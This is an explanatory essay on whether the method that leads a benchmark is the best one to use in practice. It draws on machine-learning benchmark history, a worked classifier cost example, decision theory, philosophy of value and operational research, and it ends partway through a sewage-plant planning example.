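# Is the Best Method on a Benchmark the Best Method in Practice?

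## What a benchmark measures and what "best in practice" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare methods. The word comes from land surveyors, who cut a horizontal groove into a surface, set a levelling rod on it and measured other heights from there (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Benchmarks now exist for computer chips, search engines and public services, but artificial intelligence relies on them most. Developers report benchmark scores when they announce new systems, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Someone choosing from a table of scores will usually take the method at the top, which may not be the one that serves them best.

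Suppose a consumer magazine tests vacuum cleaners by spreading 100 grams of sand on a square of carpet, running each machine over it for a minute and weighing the sand picked up. The carpet, the sand and the weighing make up the benchmark. The metric is the rule that turns a method's results into a number, here the percentage of sand removed. The objective is the quantity a method's makers set out to maximise or minimise. For one manufacturer, which designed its machine for maximum suction, the objective is suction. The buyer's goal is what she wants from the machine, whether or not anyone has written it down, such as a floor clean enough for a crawling baby, without much noise or backache on the stairs. That goal is hard to measure, so the magazine uses the percentage of sand removed as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

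If the winning machine removes 92% of the sand, 92% is its score level. The ranking is the order in which the benchmark places the machines, whatever their score levels. The best method in practice is the available one that best serves the goals of the people concerned in a given setting, taking its drawbacks into account. For a buyer who lives on the fourth floor without a lift, that may well be the machine that removes 88% of the sand but weighs half as much as the winner.

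Benchmarks in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, have a standard form. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts: a problem, a dataset with separate portions for training and testing, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, in which a program looks at a small grey image of a handwritten digit and names the digit. The best programs now get about 99.87% right. In symbols, the test error of a model *f* is

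error(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is a test case, *y*ᵢ the right answer to it, *n* the number of test cases and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, for instance 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. A leaderboard with a single metric sorts models by this average. Anything that ℓ leaves out, such as the running cost or who suffers from the mistakes, has no influence on the order.

### How benchmarks came to define progress

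For about thirty years, AI researchers had no agreed way to decide which approach worked better. Much of their funding came from DARPA, the American military's research agency. According to a history DARPA commissioned, its managers judged progress at meetings from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" (quoted in Koch and Peterson, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, 2024).

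Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, complained in 1969 that work on it was "an experience, not an experiment". *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, describes the remedy that Charles Wayne brought to DARPA in 1986. Every research group would work on the same task with the same data, and a computer would score the results by a metric fixed in advance.

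The first test, in March 1987, barely met that description. Pallett describes it in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, a record from the US National Bureau of Standards. The company BBN tested its system on 100 sentences from four speakers, and about a month later Carnegie Mellon University reported results on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. The two groups also had not agreed on scoring software. Carnegie Mellon's system could output "CITRUS-1" where the answer key had "CITRUS", and BBN's split San Diego into two entries where the key had one, so a scorer could count a correct answer as an error. Shared software was ready for the October round, and in June 1988 every kind of system was tested on the same 300 sentences.

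BBN's system was statistical, while Carnegie Mellon's relied on hand-written rules. To everyone's surprise, the statistical system came out slightly ahead, and a year later, with five more teams invited, it won decisively. Comparing the systems by word accuracy settled an argument that years of debate had left open, though Koch and Peterson note that people in the field knew the measure was crude, since it ignores how much a word matters to its sentence.

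The practice spread after a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. Researchers began to rank learning algorithms by their results on the test portion, as Hardt and Recht (2021) describe in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. The most famous ranking came in 2012 from ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. A neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. Its design was nearly that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson's analysis of 90,000 papers found that research on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013 while research on rival approaches stagnated. By then, the leading conferences had come close to requiring a record score for publication.

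Both episodes count in favour of benchmarks. Liberman credits the DARPA method with letting many small improvements add up over decades, until speech recognition and machine translation became workable in many applications. So even a crude metric can help identify the approach that later proves useful. But these episodes compared whole families of methods over many years, so they are a poor guide for a hospital or software firm, which usually has to choose soon between closely matched methods.

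### The question, and three claims people confuse

Let S(*m*) be the score of method *m* on a benchmark, and V(*m*) be how well *m* serves the people concerned in one particular setting. The question is whether the method with the highest S also has the highest V among the methods available there. If it does not, a further question is how much V people lose by choosing it, since the loss may be small.

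V is hard to measure. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose measuring it as the change in what a person can do after using a system, for a given goal and setting. They use separate indicators, such as decision quality and what the person can still do unaided later, and warn that adding them up hides information. They may be right, but naming a best method still requires weighing the indicators against each other somehow.

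Critics of benchmarks may be making any of three claims. The weak claim is that the top method on a benchmark is sometimes not the best one to use, and a single sound counterexample proves it. The strong claim is that knowing one method outscores another generally barely helps predict which will work better in practice. Proving that takes many fairly chosen comparisons. The third claim is that score levels do not carry over, so a method that gets 90% on the benchmark will not get 90% in use.

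The strong claim does not follow from the claim about levels, though people easily infer one from the other. Suppose three methods score 95, 90 and 85 on a benchmark and then 70, 66 and 61 in use. Every score has fallen, but the ranking is the same, so a buyer who trusted the leaderboard still chose the best method. If they instead score 88, 91 and 85 in use, the scores are much closer to the benchmark results, but the second method is now the best and the buyer has chosen the wrong one. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers the first pattern, where scores fall but the ranking holds, typical of image recognition.

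Much of the writing against benchmarks supports less than the strong claim. Mondal and Bhardwaj collect 28 cases in which systems with good scores disappointed in use, including code generators that left security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions. This is good evidence that a high score does not guarantee secure code, but the figure does not show whether a lower-scoring generator would have written safer code, so it does not challenge the ranking. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) goes further and concludes that benchmark success and value in deployment are "systematically disconnected". It bases this on a review of 84 papers, of which 83% reported technical performance, 30% a human-centred evaluation and 15% both. Those numbers show that researchers seldom check whether benchmark success and value in deployment go together, but not what they would find if they did.

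*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) argues that no dataset can stand for everything, so current benchmarks do not measure general ability. One can accept this and still trust a benchmark of chest X-rays to rank programs that read chest X-rays. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that benchmarks exist because nobody can test a system on every input it will meet.

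### Two classifiers and 1,000 patients

Arithmetic alone is enough to show the weak claim. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have an illness, and two programs, called classifiers, each label every patient ill or well.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 40 | 80 |
| Ill patients missed | 60 | 20 |
| False alarms | 40 | 110 |
| Total errors | 100 | 130 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |

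A wins on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, and most leaderboards of this kind would rank that way. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers, with a share above 50%.

If a missed illness does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, A's errors do 60*k* + 40 units of harm and B's do 20*k* + 110, where one unit is the harm from one false alarm. B does less harm than A when *k* is above 1.75. If the two errors are equally bad, A is better, with 100 units of harm against B's 130. If a missed illness is ten times as bad, A's total rises to 640 and B's to 310.

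Flores and colleagues generalize this point by assigning a cost of *c* to a false alarm and 1 − *c* to a miss. If R is the average cost per patient, accuracy equals 1 − 2R only when *c* = ½. Anyone who ranks methods by accuracy is therefore treating the two errors as equally costly, usually without meaning to. The switch from A to B comes at *c* = 4/11, where a miss costs 1.75 times as much as a false alarm, the same ratio as before.

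A crude rule that calls every patient well misses all 100 ill people and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as A's. An equally crude rule that calls every patient ill has an accuracy of 10% and a cost of 900, but that cost is lower than B's once *k* exceeds 39.5. Such a *k* could be reasonable for a deadly illness with a cheap and harmless follow-up test, and the least accurate method would then be the best one to use.

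### Five steps from the leaderboard to the user

The order of methods can change for reasons other than the cost ratio. Getting from "top of the benchmark" to "best for this user" takes five steps: from test cases to real cases, from the metric to the goal, from the method alone to the method as someone uses it, from the average user to this one, and from a measure nobody targets to one everybody targets. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar chain of inferences from score to decision. Following the educational measurement scholar Michael Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failure can be enough to undermine the conclusion. Rankings are a little more robust, since a step may hurt every method without changing their order. A step changes the choice only if it hurts the leader more than a rival.

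Real cases can differ from test cases even when the metric is right. This is the problem of external validity, the degree to which a result from one setting holds in others. If A and B moved to a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, and each kept its rates of misses and false alarms, A would make about 211 errors and B about 146. B would now lead on accuracy too, 85% to 79%. The test sample can also be too small to tell the leading methods apart. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine a 2017 contest in which teams submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. When researchers redrew the test set at random from the same data, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time.

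Whether a metric reflects the goal is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. ImageNet's metric gave a program five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks. If the dog is sitting on a street with a mailbox and a sign, most people would prefer a program that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, but the metric counts that answer as wrong.

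A classifier also helps a patient only if a doctor or nurse acts on its alarm. B raises 190 alarms, more than half of them false, and A raises 80. Suppose the staff act on all of A's alarms but only a random half of B's, because the number of alarms wears them down. B then leads to help for 40 ill patients, the same as A, but to 55 needless follow-ups compared with A's 40. A is then better at every cost ratio, which testing the two classifiers on their own could not have shown.

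The right ratio also differs between users. A hospital might settle on 5 as a fair average and buy B, while some of its patients would choose 1. Flores and colleagues give prostate cancer as a case where patients' preferences diverge, because a missed cancer may kill and needless treatment may leave a man impotent. For a patient who dreads the treatment more than most, A can be the better classifier even if the hospital was right to buy B.

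A measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. If hospitals start buying by accuracy, for example, B's makers can easily raise its accuracy from 87% to 90% by switching off the alarms altogether. B would then find none of the ill patients, instead of the 80 it found before.

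## Philosophical arguments: best for what purpose, and for whom

The two classifiers changed places once a missed illness cost more than a false alarm, and changed back for a patient who dreaded the treatment. Philosophers have an argument for expecting such reversals wherever people choose by a score:

1. A method is good or bad only relative to a purpose.
2. People have several purposes at once. Their purposes change with the situation, and people form some of them only while they are choosing.
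3. A metric fixes one weighting of those purposes before anyone chooses.
4. So the method with the highest score need not be the best one for a given person.

The conclusion is worded "need not" because the premises support only a weak claim, that the top method is sometimes the wrong one to use. They don't establish how often this happens, and on some benchmarks the winner could suit everybody. For example, if one vacuum cleaner removes more sand than its rivals and is also lighter, quieter and cheaper, then everyone who cares only about those four things should buy it, however they weigh them against each other. A rival can be the better choice for someone only if it beats the winner in some respect that person cares about.

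### Adequate for a purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker defends the first premise for scientific models. She would judge a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose, rather than by the common standard of how faithfully it represents its subject. On her account, a model is adequate if a certain kind of user, following a certain procedure in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose with it. The model has to suit the purpose, user, procedure and circumstances together, so a model that is adequate for one user or procedure can be inadequate for another.

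One of her examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters want to know whether the water at particular places on the coast will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. A model that took three days to run would be useless to them, even if it simulated the sea more accurately than any other. Less obviously, a model could also serve them poorly if one of its simplifications magnified errors that are common in their starting data. The same model might do well in an office with better measurements.

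Parker's view leaves room for rankings. In her account, a model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but its fitness for that purpose can be a matter of degree. A teaching model that reliably raises pupils' marks by ten points is fitter than one that reliably raises them by two. She rejects rankings that specify no purpose. She also accepts that faithful models are useful for many purposes, which helps defenders of benchmarks. A buyer who knows only that one model is more accurate than another has some reason to start with the more accurate one.

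Judging everything by its purpose also has a practical difficulty. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that the approach can fail when the people who produce data are not the people who use it. Benchmark makers are usually in that position, because they publish a test that other people then use for purposes the makers never hear about. A general metric may be the best they can offer, which leaves users to work out whether it suits their purpose.

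### Preferences that depend on the menu

The second premise combines several claims about what people want, some more secure than others. People obviously have more than one purpose. The claim that their purposes change with the situation needs more support, which the economist Amartya Sen provided with examples from good manners.

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) describes preferences as menu-dependent because adding an option can reverse a person's order of two others, even if she does not choose the new one. A polite guest takes nothing from a basket with one apple left, but would take that apple if the basket held two. An extra option can also carry information. Someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea may decide to go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Who does the choosing can matter too. A guest at a garden party might be delighted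 if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself.

Each method in a table of accuracy scores is scored separately, so adding a third method never reverses the order of the first two. For most purchases, such as a vacuum cleaner, this does no harm. But an accountant might be content with a company's tax software until she learned that the company also sells a version for hiding income. She would then have a reason not to trust the company, and the table could not reflect it because the first program would make as many errors as before.

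Sen thought a suitably general account of maximising could still cover such cases, provided economists gave up some of the regularities they usually assume. He distinguished optimising, which is choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which is choosing an option that no other is better than. The donkey in the old story, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them, has no optimal choice. It does have two maximal ones, since neither haystack is better than the other and both are better than starving. The donkey's mistake was to wait instead of choosing either haystack, and people also often have to choose before they have finished judging their options.

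### Neither better, worse nor equal

Someone may be unable to rank two options because she lacks information or because the options are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks there is another possibility.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes a career in law and a career in philosophy, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it better than the other. But raising the lawyer's pay by $1,000 improves the law career and does not seem to make it better than the philosophy career, so the two were not equal. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument and credits it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa.

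Chang answers the objection that one career may really be better even though the chooser cannot tell. She starts with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. Someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a fragrant cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing. Chang admits that people don't have the same authority over which career is better as they have over their own tastes, so for careers she relies on a weaker point. A hiring committee may study two philosophers' writings exhaustively and conclude that neither shows more talent. Its members would say they had found evidence for that conclusion, not just that they had failed to find evidence for a different one.

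Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Many philosophers would call such options incomparable. Suppose Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative. Imagine a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. If one small change in one respect never makes a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with everyone in the row, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls being "on a par".

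This last step is the most disputed. Henrik Andersson objects to it in *Parity and Comparability*, and other critics suspect that hard comparisons are merely vague, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang replies that people can settle a vague case by agreeing where to draw the line, but settling a hard choice between careers by an arbitrary rule leaves open how the careers compare.

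For a person choosing between methods, the small-improvement argument matters more than the name of the relation. Two dictation programs might both get 92% of words right, one quick and the other easy to correct. If the quick one improves to 92.3%, it ranks first, but a writer who could not decide between them before probably still won't be able to, because the gain is only three words in a thousand. Parity offers only limited support for critics of benchmarks, though, because if the programs are on a par for her, the leader is not a worse choice. Her indecision is also more likely to come from ignorance than indecision between coffee and tea is, because few buyers have used both programs long enough to know what they think of them.

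### Preferences people build as they choose

The claim that people form some purposes only while choosing comes from psychology. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and another gives a 10% chance of winning $90, so each is worth $9 on average. When experimenters ask people to choose between bets like these, many choose the one they are more likely to win. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. Their answers imply opposite preferences, though both questions are supposed to reveal the same one.

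In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes from such reversals that people often construct their preferences as they answer. The reversals violate "procedure invariance", the assumption in theories of rational choice that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same order of preference. Reviewing this research, the legal scholar Dan Simon (2007) adds that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding.

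Researchers have found that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, which makes it harder to repair a benchmark by asking users what they want. A magazine could survey its readers on how much suction they would give up for a lighter vacuum cleaner, and get one answer from a question about prices and another from a choice between two models. Neither answer would be the true one. But some preferences are fairly stable. A buyer who lives on the fourth floor without a lift already knows that weight matters to her. Construction is most likely to cause trouble when people are unfamiliar with what they are judging and have never had to make the trade-off.

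### When the score becomes the goal

The third premise is that a metric fixes one weighting in advance. When the two classifiers were compared by accuracy, a missed illness and a false alarm counted as equally bad. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that a fixed weighting can also change the people who use it.

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple who took their Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long holiday with a friend. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's target. The step count was clearer than anything else they cared about, and Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps were more important than art or friendship.

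Nguyen calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, her setting presents a simplified version of them, usually as a number. Third, "the simplified version takes over," as he says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), meaning that she adopts it unaltered and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of life.

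Most uses of a metric are not value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff can count her steps for a few months and stop if she feels no better. She is still judging the step count by her fuller idea of health. Value capture can be hard to notice in oneself. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth while judging every paper he writes by its citations. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because the person keeps the old words for the value but uses the metric to decide what they mean in practice.

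Nguyen's best evidence comes from rankings of American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after the magazine *US News and World Report* began to publish them. Before that, schools had different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to ask themselves which they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them, and most schools abandoned their missions to protect their rank. In Nguyen's account, a dean who chases the ranking because donations depend on it is responding to an incentive and may privately despise the ranking, whereas an applicant has been captured if she has come to believe that the highest-ranked school is the best one for her.

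The same distinction applies to machine learning, where leading conferences almost required a record score for publication. A researcher can chase records in order to publish without believing that a record is what makes research good. The law-school evidence shows that capture by a ranking can happen, but we would need separate evidence to conclude that it has happened among people who choose software.

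Where value capture does happen, it becomes harder to say which method is best in practice, because a captured person's goal is the score itself. If asked whether the top-ranked option served her well, she will say yes. Nguyen would reply that other signs, such as boredom and exhaustion, can show that it didn't. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, which made him miserable. The scale measured difficulty correctly, but he needed something else from climbing. He came home happy once he began to look for elegant climbs and tried to do them gracefully.

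### The objection from utility theory

An economist could accept nearly all of this and still deny that it counts against optimising. If the method that wins a benchmark is wrong for some buyer, the economist would say, someone specified the wrong objective and should specify the right one and optimise that.

Someone with many purposes can still rank the options by a single number. Suppose the winning vacuum cleaner removes 92% of the sand and weighs 8 kilograms, while its rival removes 88% and weighs 4. The buyer on the fourth floor would give up two percentage points of sand for each kilogram saved. She would score the machines 92 − 16 = 76 and 88 − 8 = 80, so she should buy the lighter one. A buyer on the ground floor who would give up only half a point per kilogram would score them 88 and 86, and should buy the heavier one. Each buyer's scores take account of everything that buyer cares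 about. If a buyer's purposes change with the situation, the formula can include the situation too.

Expected utility theory makes this point general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats it as a minimal account of rationality, one that requires a person's preferences to fit together and does not judge what she prefers. In the standard version, A ≽ B means that she finds A at least as good as B, where A and B may be gambles, and A ≻ B means that she finds A better. Her preferences must obey four axioms:

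- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some probability *p* at which she finds B exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- **Independence:** if A ≽ B, then she also finds a gamble between A and C at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A, and the reverse holds too.

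John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if preferences obey these axioms, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that

A ≽ B exactly when Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *q*ⱼ*u*(*b*ⱼ)

where A gives outcome *a*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, and B gives outcome *b*ⱼ with probability *q*ⱼ. The person need not do any sums. As the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains, she evaluates her options *as if* she were aiming to maximise expected utility. A benchmark that used her *u* as its metric, on the cases she will really meet, would put the right method at the top.

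Chang's career example conflicts with completeness. Let A be the law career, A⁺ the same career with the extra $1,000, and B the philosophy career. If neither A nor B is better, completeness implies that they are equally good. Since A⁺ ≻ A, transitivity then implies A⁺ ≻ B, which people deny. They must give up either completeness or transitivity, and Chang gives up completeness. She would still call A and B comparable, because they are on a par, but the axiom as written fails.

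Sen's guest violates an assumption that is unstated in the list. The symbol ≽ has no term for the menu, so the theory assumes that the order of two options is the same on every menu that contains them. Someone who chooses *y* from a long menu therefore cannot reject it in favour of *x* when the menu shrinks to those two, but the guest does this with the apple. People's responses to Slovic's bets violate a related assumption, that the order is the same however one asks. None of these cases is evidence against continuity or independence.

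A utility theorist can reply that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and that the guest's choices are consistent once we describe the options more fully. That is fair, but if the theorist may split an option in two whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice could ever break the rule. The theorist also concedes the benchmark critic's point, because the fuller description contains facts about the situation that a table of scores leaves out.

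For Chang's cases, the theorist can drop completeness and use a set of functions instead of one, so that A beats B only if every function in the set ranks A higher. Suppose a buyer knows only that saving a kilogram is worth between half a point and two points of sand to her. The heavy machine is better if a kilogram is worth less than one point, and the light one is better if it is worth more, so neither beats the other. If the heavy machine improves from 92% to 93%, the switching point rises to 1.25 points. That is still inside her range, so the small improvement doesn't settle the choice, just as it didn't with the careers. Chang thinks that such partial orderings still leave out parity as an attitude of its own, but they show that someone can reason carefully with numbers without finding a single winner.

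The objection succeeds against the view that optimising is itself a mistake, but it does not justify ordinary leaderboards. The theorem derives the function from a person's preferences over all the options, so it cannot provide weights for someone who has yet to work out what she prefers. It also gives a separate function for each person. The two buyers of vacuum cleaners obey every axiom, and no single ranking is right for both of them. Because people weigh things differently, the top scorer need not be best for a given person, even if Sen's and Chang's arguments fail.

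Sen's and Chang's arguments affect which remedy would work. If the utility theorist is right, a benchmark could publish its separate measurements and let each user weight them, but if Chang is right, some choices will still be open after the user has done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods, which have no common scale, among four major challenges to expected utility theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the same challenge against engineers who model human values as a utility function. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that even AI agents built to pursue several objectives at once cannot recognise when two options are incommensurable.

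Such a machine might as well toss a coin, which Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, thinks is wrong when options are on a par. She accepts a coin toss when options are incomparable or the chooser is uncertain. She proposes machines that identify choices between options on a par and leave them to a person. Her proposal is attractive for choosing a career, but it may be too elaborate for choosing dictation software.

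### In defence of fixed metrics

Even if people differ this much, having everyone judge for herself has two problems. A judgement that fits one person closely is hard for anyone else to check, and people make many choices on behalf of others.

Nguyen, though a critic of metrics, explains their advantages well with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was small in a fertile valley and large on poor soil. For a king who wanted to reward his soldiers equally, a hide was a better measure than an acre because it reflected what the land could support. But only local people could say how big a hide was. An acre is the same everywhere, so a distant official can count acres, compare them and detect false reports. Porter's general point is that people can easily use numbers far from where they were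 collected *because* the local detail has been removed.

Like the acre, a benchmark is a common standard, so a hospital in one country can compare its program with another hospital's, and an outsider can repeat the test. A published metric also makes favouritism harder. A purchasing manager who wants to help a friend's company can always say that its vacuum cleaner "fits our needs", but he cannot easily say that it picked up more sand than a rival's if it didn't. Similarly, once DARPA tested speech systems, researchers could no longer make up for a poor system by sounding confident in meetings.

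Favouritism can shift to the earlier decision about what to measure. A manufacturer whose vacuum cleaners are good with sand and bad with pet hair will argue for testing on sand. At least that argument can take place in public, before anyone knows who has won, and critics can object to a specific rule.

People can lose sight of things they value even when they choose their own metric. Nguyen took part in a campaign to protect the humanities at his university. The group needed demands that the administration could understand and later representatives could track, so it settled on a 5% increase in posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He had also wanted more creative work, but that never became a target because nobody could count it. He accepts such losses for some shared projects, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, but sees little reason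 to accept them in music or exercise.

His distinction is a sensible guide for benchmarks too. A health service that buys one program for millions of patients owes them a reason they can inspect, and a public score is part of that reason even if it fits no patient perfectly. Someone buying a vacuum cleaner for her own flat doesn't have to justify her choice to anyone, so she can ignore the rankings if the top-ranked model hurts her back.

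### Is it rational to take less than the best?

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote rejected the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that a person who can identify the best option should take it. The economist Herbert Simon had already recommended satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, to people who lack the time or knowledge to find the best one. Slote went further and argued that it can be rational to turn down a better option that a person knows about and that takes no extra effort to get. In his view, someone who has had a good lunch may rationally refuse a free snack she would enjoy, because she is fine as she is. He made a similar claim about morality, arguing that a hotel manager who finds a decent room for a stranded family has acted rightly even if a better room was available.

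The usual reply is that such people are maximising after all, and that the story leaves out some drawbacks of the better option. The snack might spoil her dinner, and looking for a better room takes the manager away from other guests. Slote could change the story to remove each drawback. His critics could then say that the woman values moderation, and that she would lose some of it by eating the snack. This reply has the same weakness as the redescription of Sen's apple, because if every refusal of something better proves a hidden drawback, nothing anyone did could count against the theory.

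Yet Slote's position is uncomfortable when the better option really requires nothing extra. Philip Pettit asked what reason a person could have for choosing the option she thinks is worse. Having enough is a good reason to stop searching, but a poor reason to refuse a better option that is already available. Ben Bradley later pointed out a further problem with the moral version. If morality requires only doing enough good, a person might be free to go out of her way to prevent a better outcome, as long as an acceptable one remained.

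People seldom need to settle this to choose between methods. Suppose a hospital keeps a program that is right 88% of the time because switching to one that is right 92% of the time would mean three months of retraining. Given the time retraining takes, the old program may be the best one for that hospital. Slote's claim would apply only if the new program were free, needed no training and was better in every way the staff and patients cared about. It is hard to imagine a doctor defending the decision to turn down such a program when people's health is at stake.

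## Decision science: when the optimum of a model is the wrong choice

Slote's diner already knew which option was better, but people who plan factories, sewers or investments have to calculate it, and any model they use leaves things out. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Herbert Simon said that decision makers can find "optimum solutions for a simplified world" or satisfactory solutions for a more realistic one. He thought neither approach was better in general.

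Simon had used the simplifying approach to schedule production. A company with uneven sales can change its output every month, which means hiring and firing, or keep output steady and pay to store the surplus. Calculating the cheapest schedule exactly was too laborious, so Simon and his colleagues assumed that all the costs followed quadratic curves. A simple linear formula then gave the best schedule, and the company needed only a forecast of average sales, not the probability of every possible level. The formula was optimal for a company with quadratic costs, but at best satisfactory for a real company, whose costs only roughly fit those curves.

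When people satisfice, their standard for "good enough" rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Simon called this standard an aspiration level. An economist can redescribe satisficing as optimising, with the searcher stopping once the likely gain from looking further is too small to justify it. Simon himself had proved this equivalence for a person selling a house. But he objected that the seller would have to estimate the costs and gains of searching, in a situation that was already too complicated for her.

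Herbert Simon first met the problem in the 1930s, when two officials in Milwaukee kept arguing over how to divide the playground budget between maintenance and play supervision. The method in economics textbooks was to compare the benefit of one more dollar spent on each, but nobody could measure that benefit. One official thought of a playground as greenery in a grey city and the other as a place where children play with adult guidance, so each judged spending by a smaller goal of his own. Many proxies begin this way, when people cannot tell how a choice affects the real goal.

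Simplified models can still be very useful. Simon reported some agreement that American firms cut their inventories significantly after adopting formal rules for when and how much to reorder.

### Ackoff against optimisation

Operational research, the use of mathematical models to advise organisations, grew out of military planning in the Second World War. Russell Ackoff was one of the pioneers of its civilian use. In their 1960s textbook, *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, he and Maurice Sasieni wrote that the optimum of a model is never the best solution to the real problem, but that the optimum of a good model is a good approximation to it.

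In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), Ackoff attacked the field's idea of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. The paper opens with "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried", a line that INFORMS, the American professional society, quoted in its obituary of him (2009).

Ackoff argued that managers face what he called messes, systems of changing problems that affect one another, rather than separate problems. For example, the best possible timetable for a hospital's operating theatres may send more patients to the recovery ward than it has beds for. *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) recounts Ackoff's complaint that analysts picked and distorted problems to suit their favourite techniques. They also tried to predict the future and prepare for it, when an organisation can often change it. Ackoff wanted analysts to plan with the people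 involved instead of for them.

Looking back after twenty years, Pidd judged Ackoff half right. Methods for handling messes had found a place in the field, especially in Britain. But large optimisation models had also succeeded in dynamic pricing, where a company keeps adjusting its prices to demand, so Ackoff was probably wrong to expect little from mathematics in strategic work. Ackoff had not denied that optimisation helps with tactical jobs such as scheduling. His critique is strongest for problems whose boundaries nobody can define, and the problems in a benchmark always have defined boundaries.

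### Why the best plan can look inferior

In the same year as Ackoff's broad complaint, the engineer E. Downey Brill made a narrower one that is easier to check, in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. Many planners had already accepted that cost was not all that mattered and built models with several objectives. In such a model, a plan is inferior if some other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Planners discard the inferior plans and choose among the rest.

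Suppose a town has to treat 10 million litres of sewage a day and could build treatment plants at any of these sites. Its engineers model the cost and the river pollution, but not the smell.

| | Riverside | Quarry | Airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $1,000,000 | $1,040,000 | $1,090,000 |
| Pollution per year (tonnes) | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| Homes that would smell it (not in the model) | 600 | 40 | 0 |

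The riverside plan beats the other two on both cost and pollution. Now suppose the council would pay $1,000 a year to avoid a tonne of pollution and $200 a year to spare one home the smell. With those amounts added, the riverside plan costs $1,140,000, the quarry $1,069,000 and the airport $1,114,000. The quarry plan, which the engineers had discarded, is now the best of the three.

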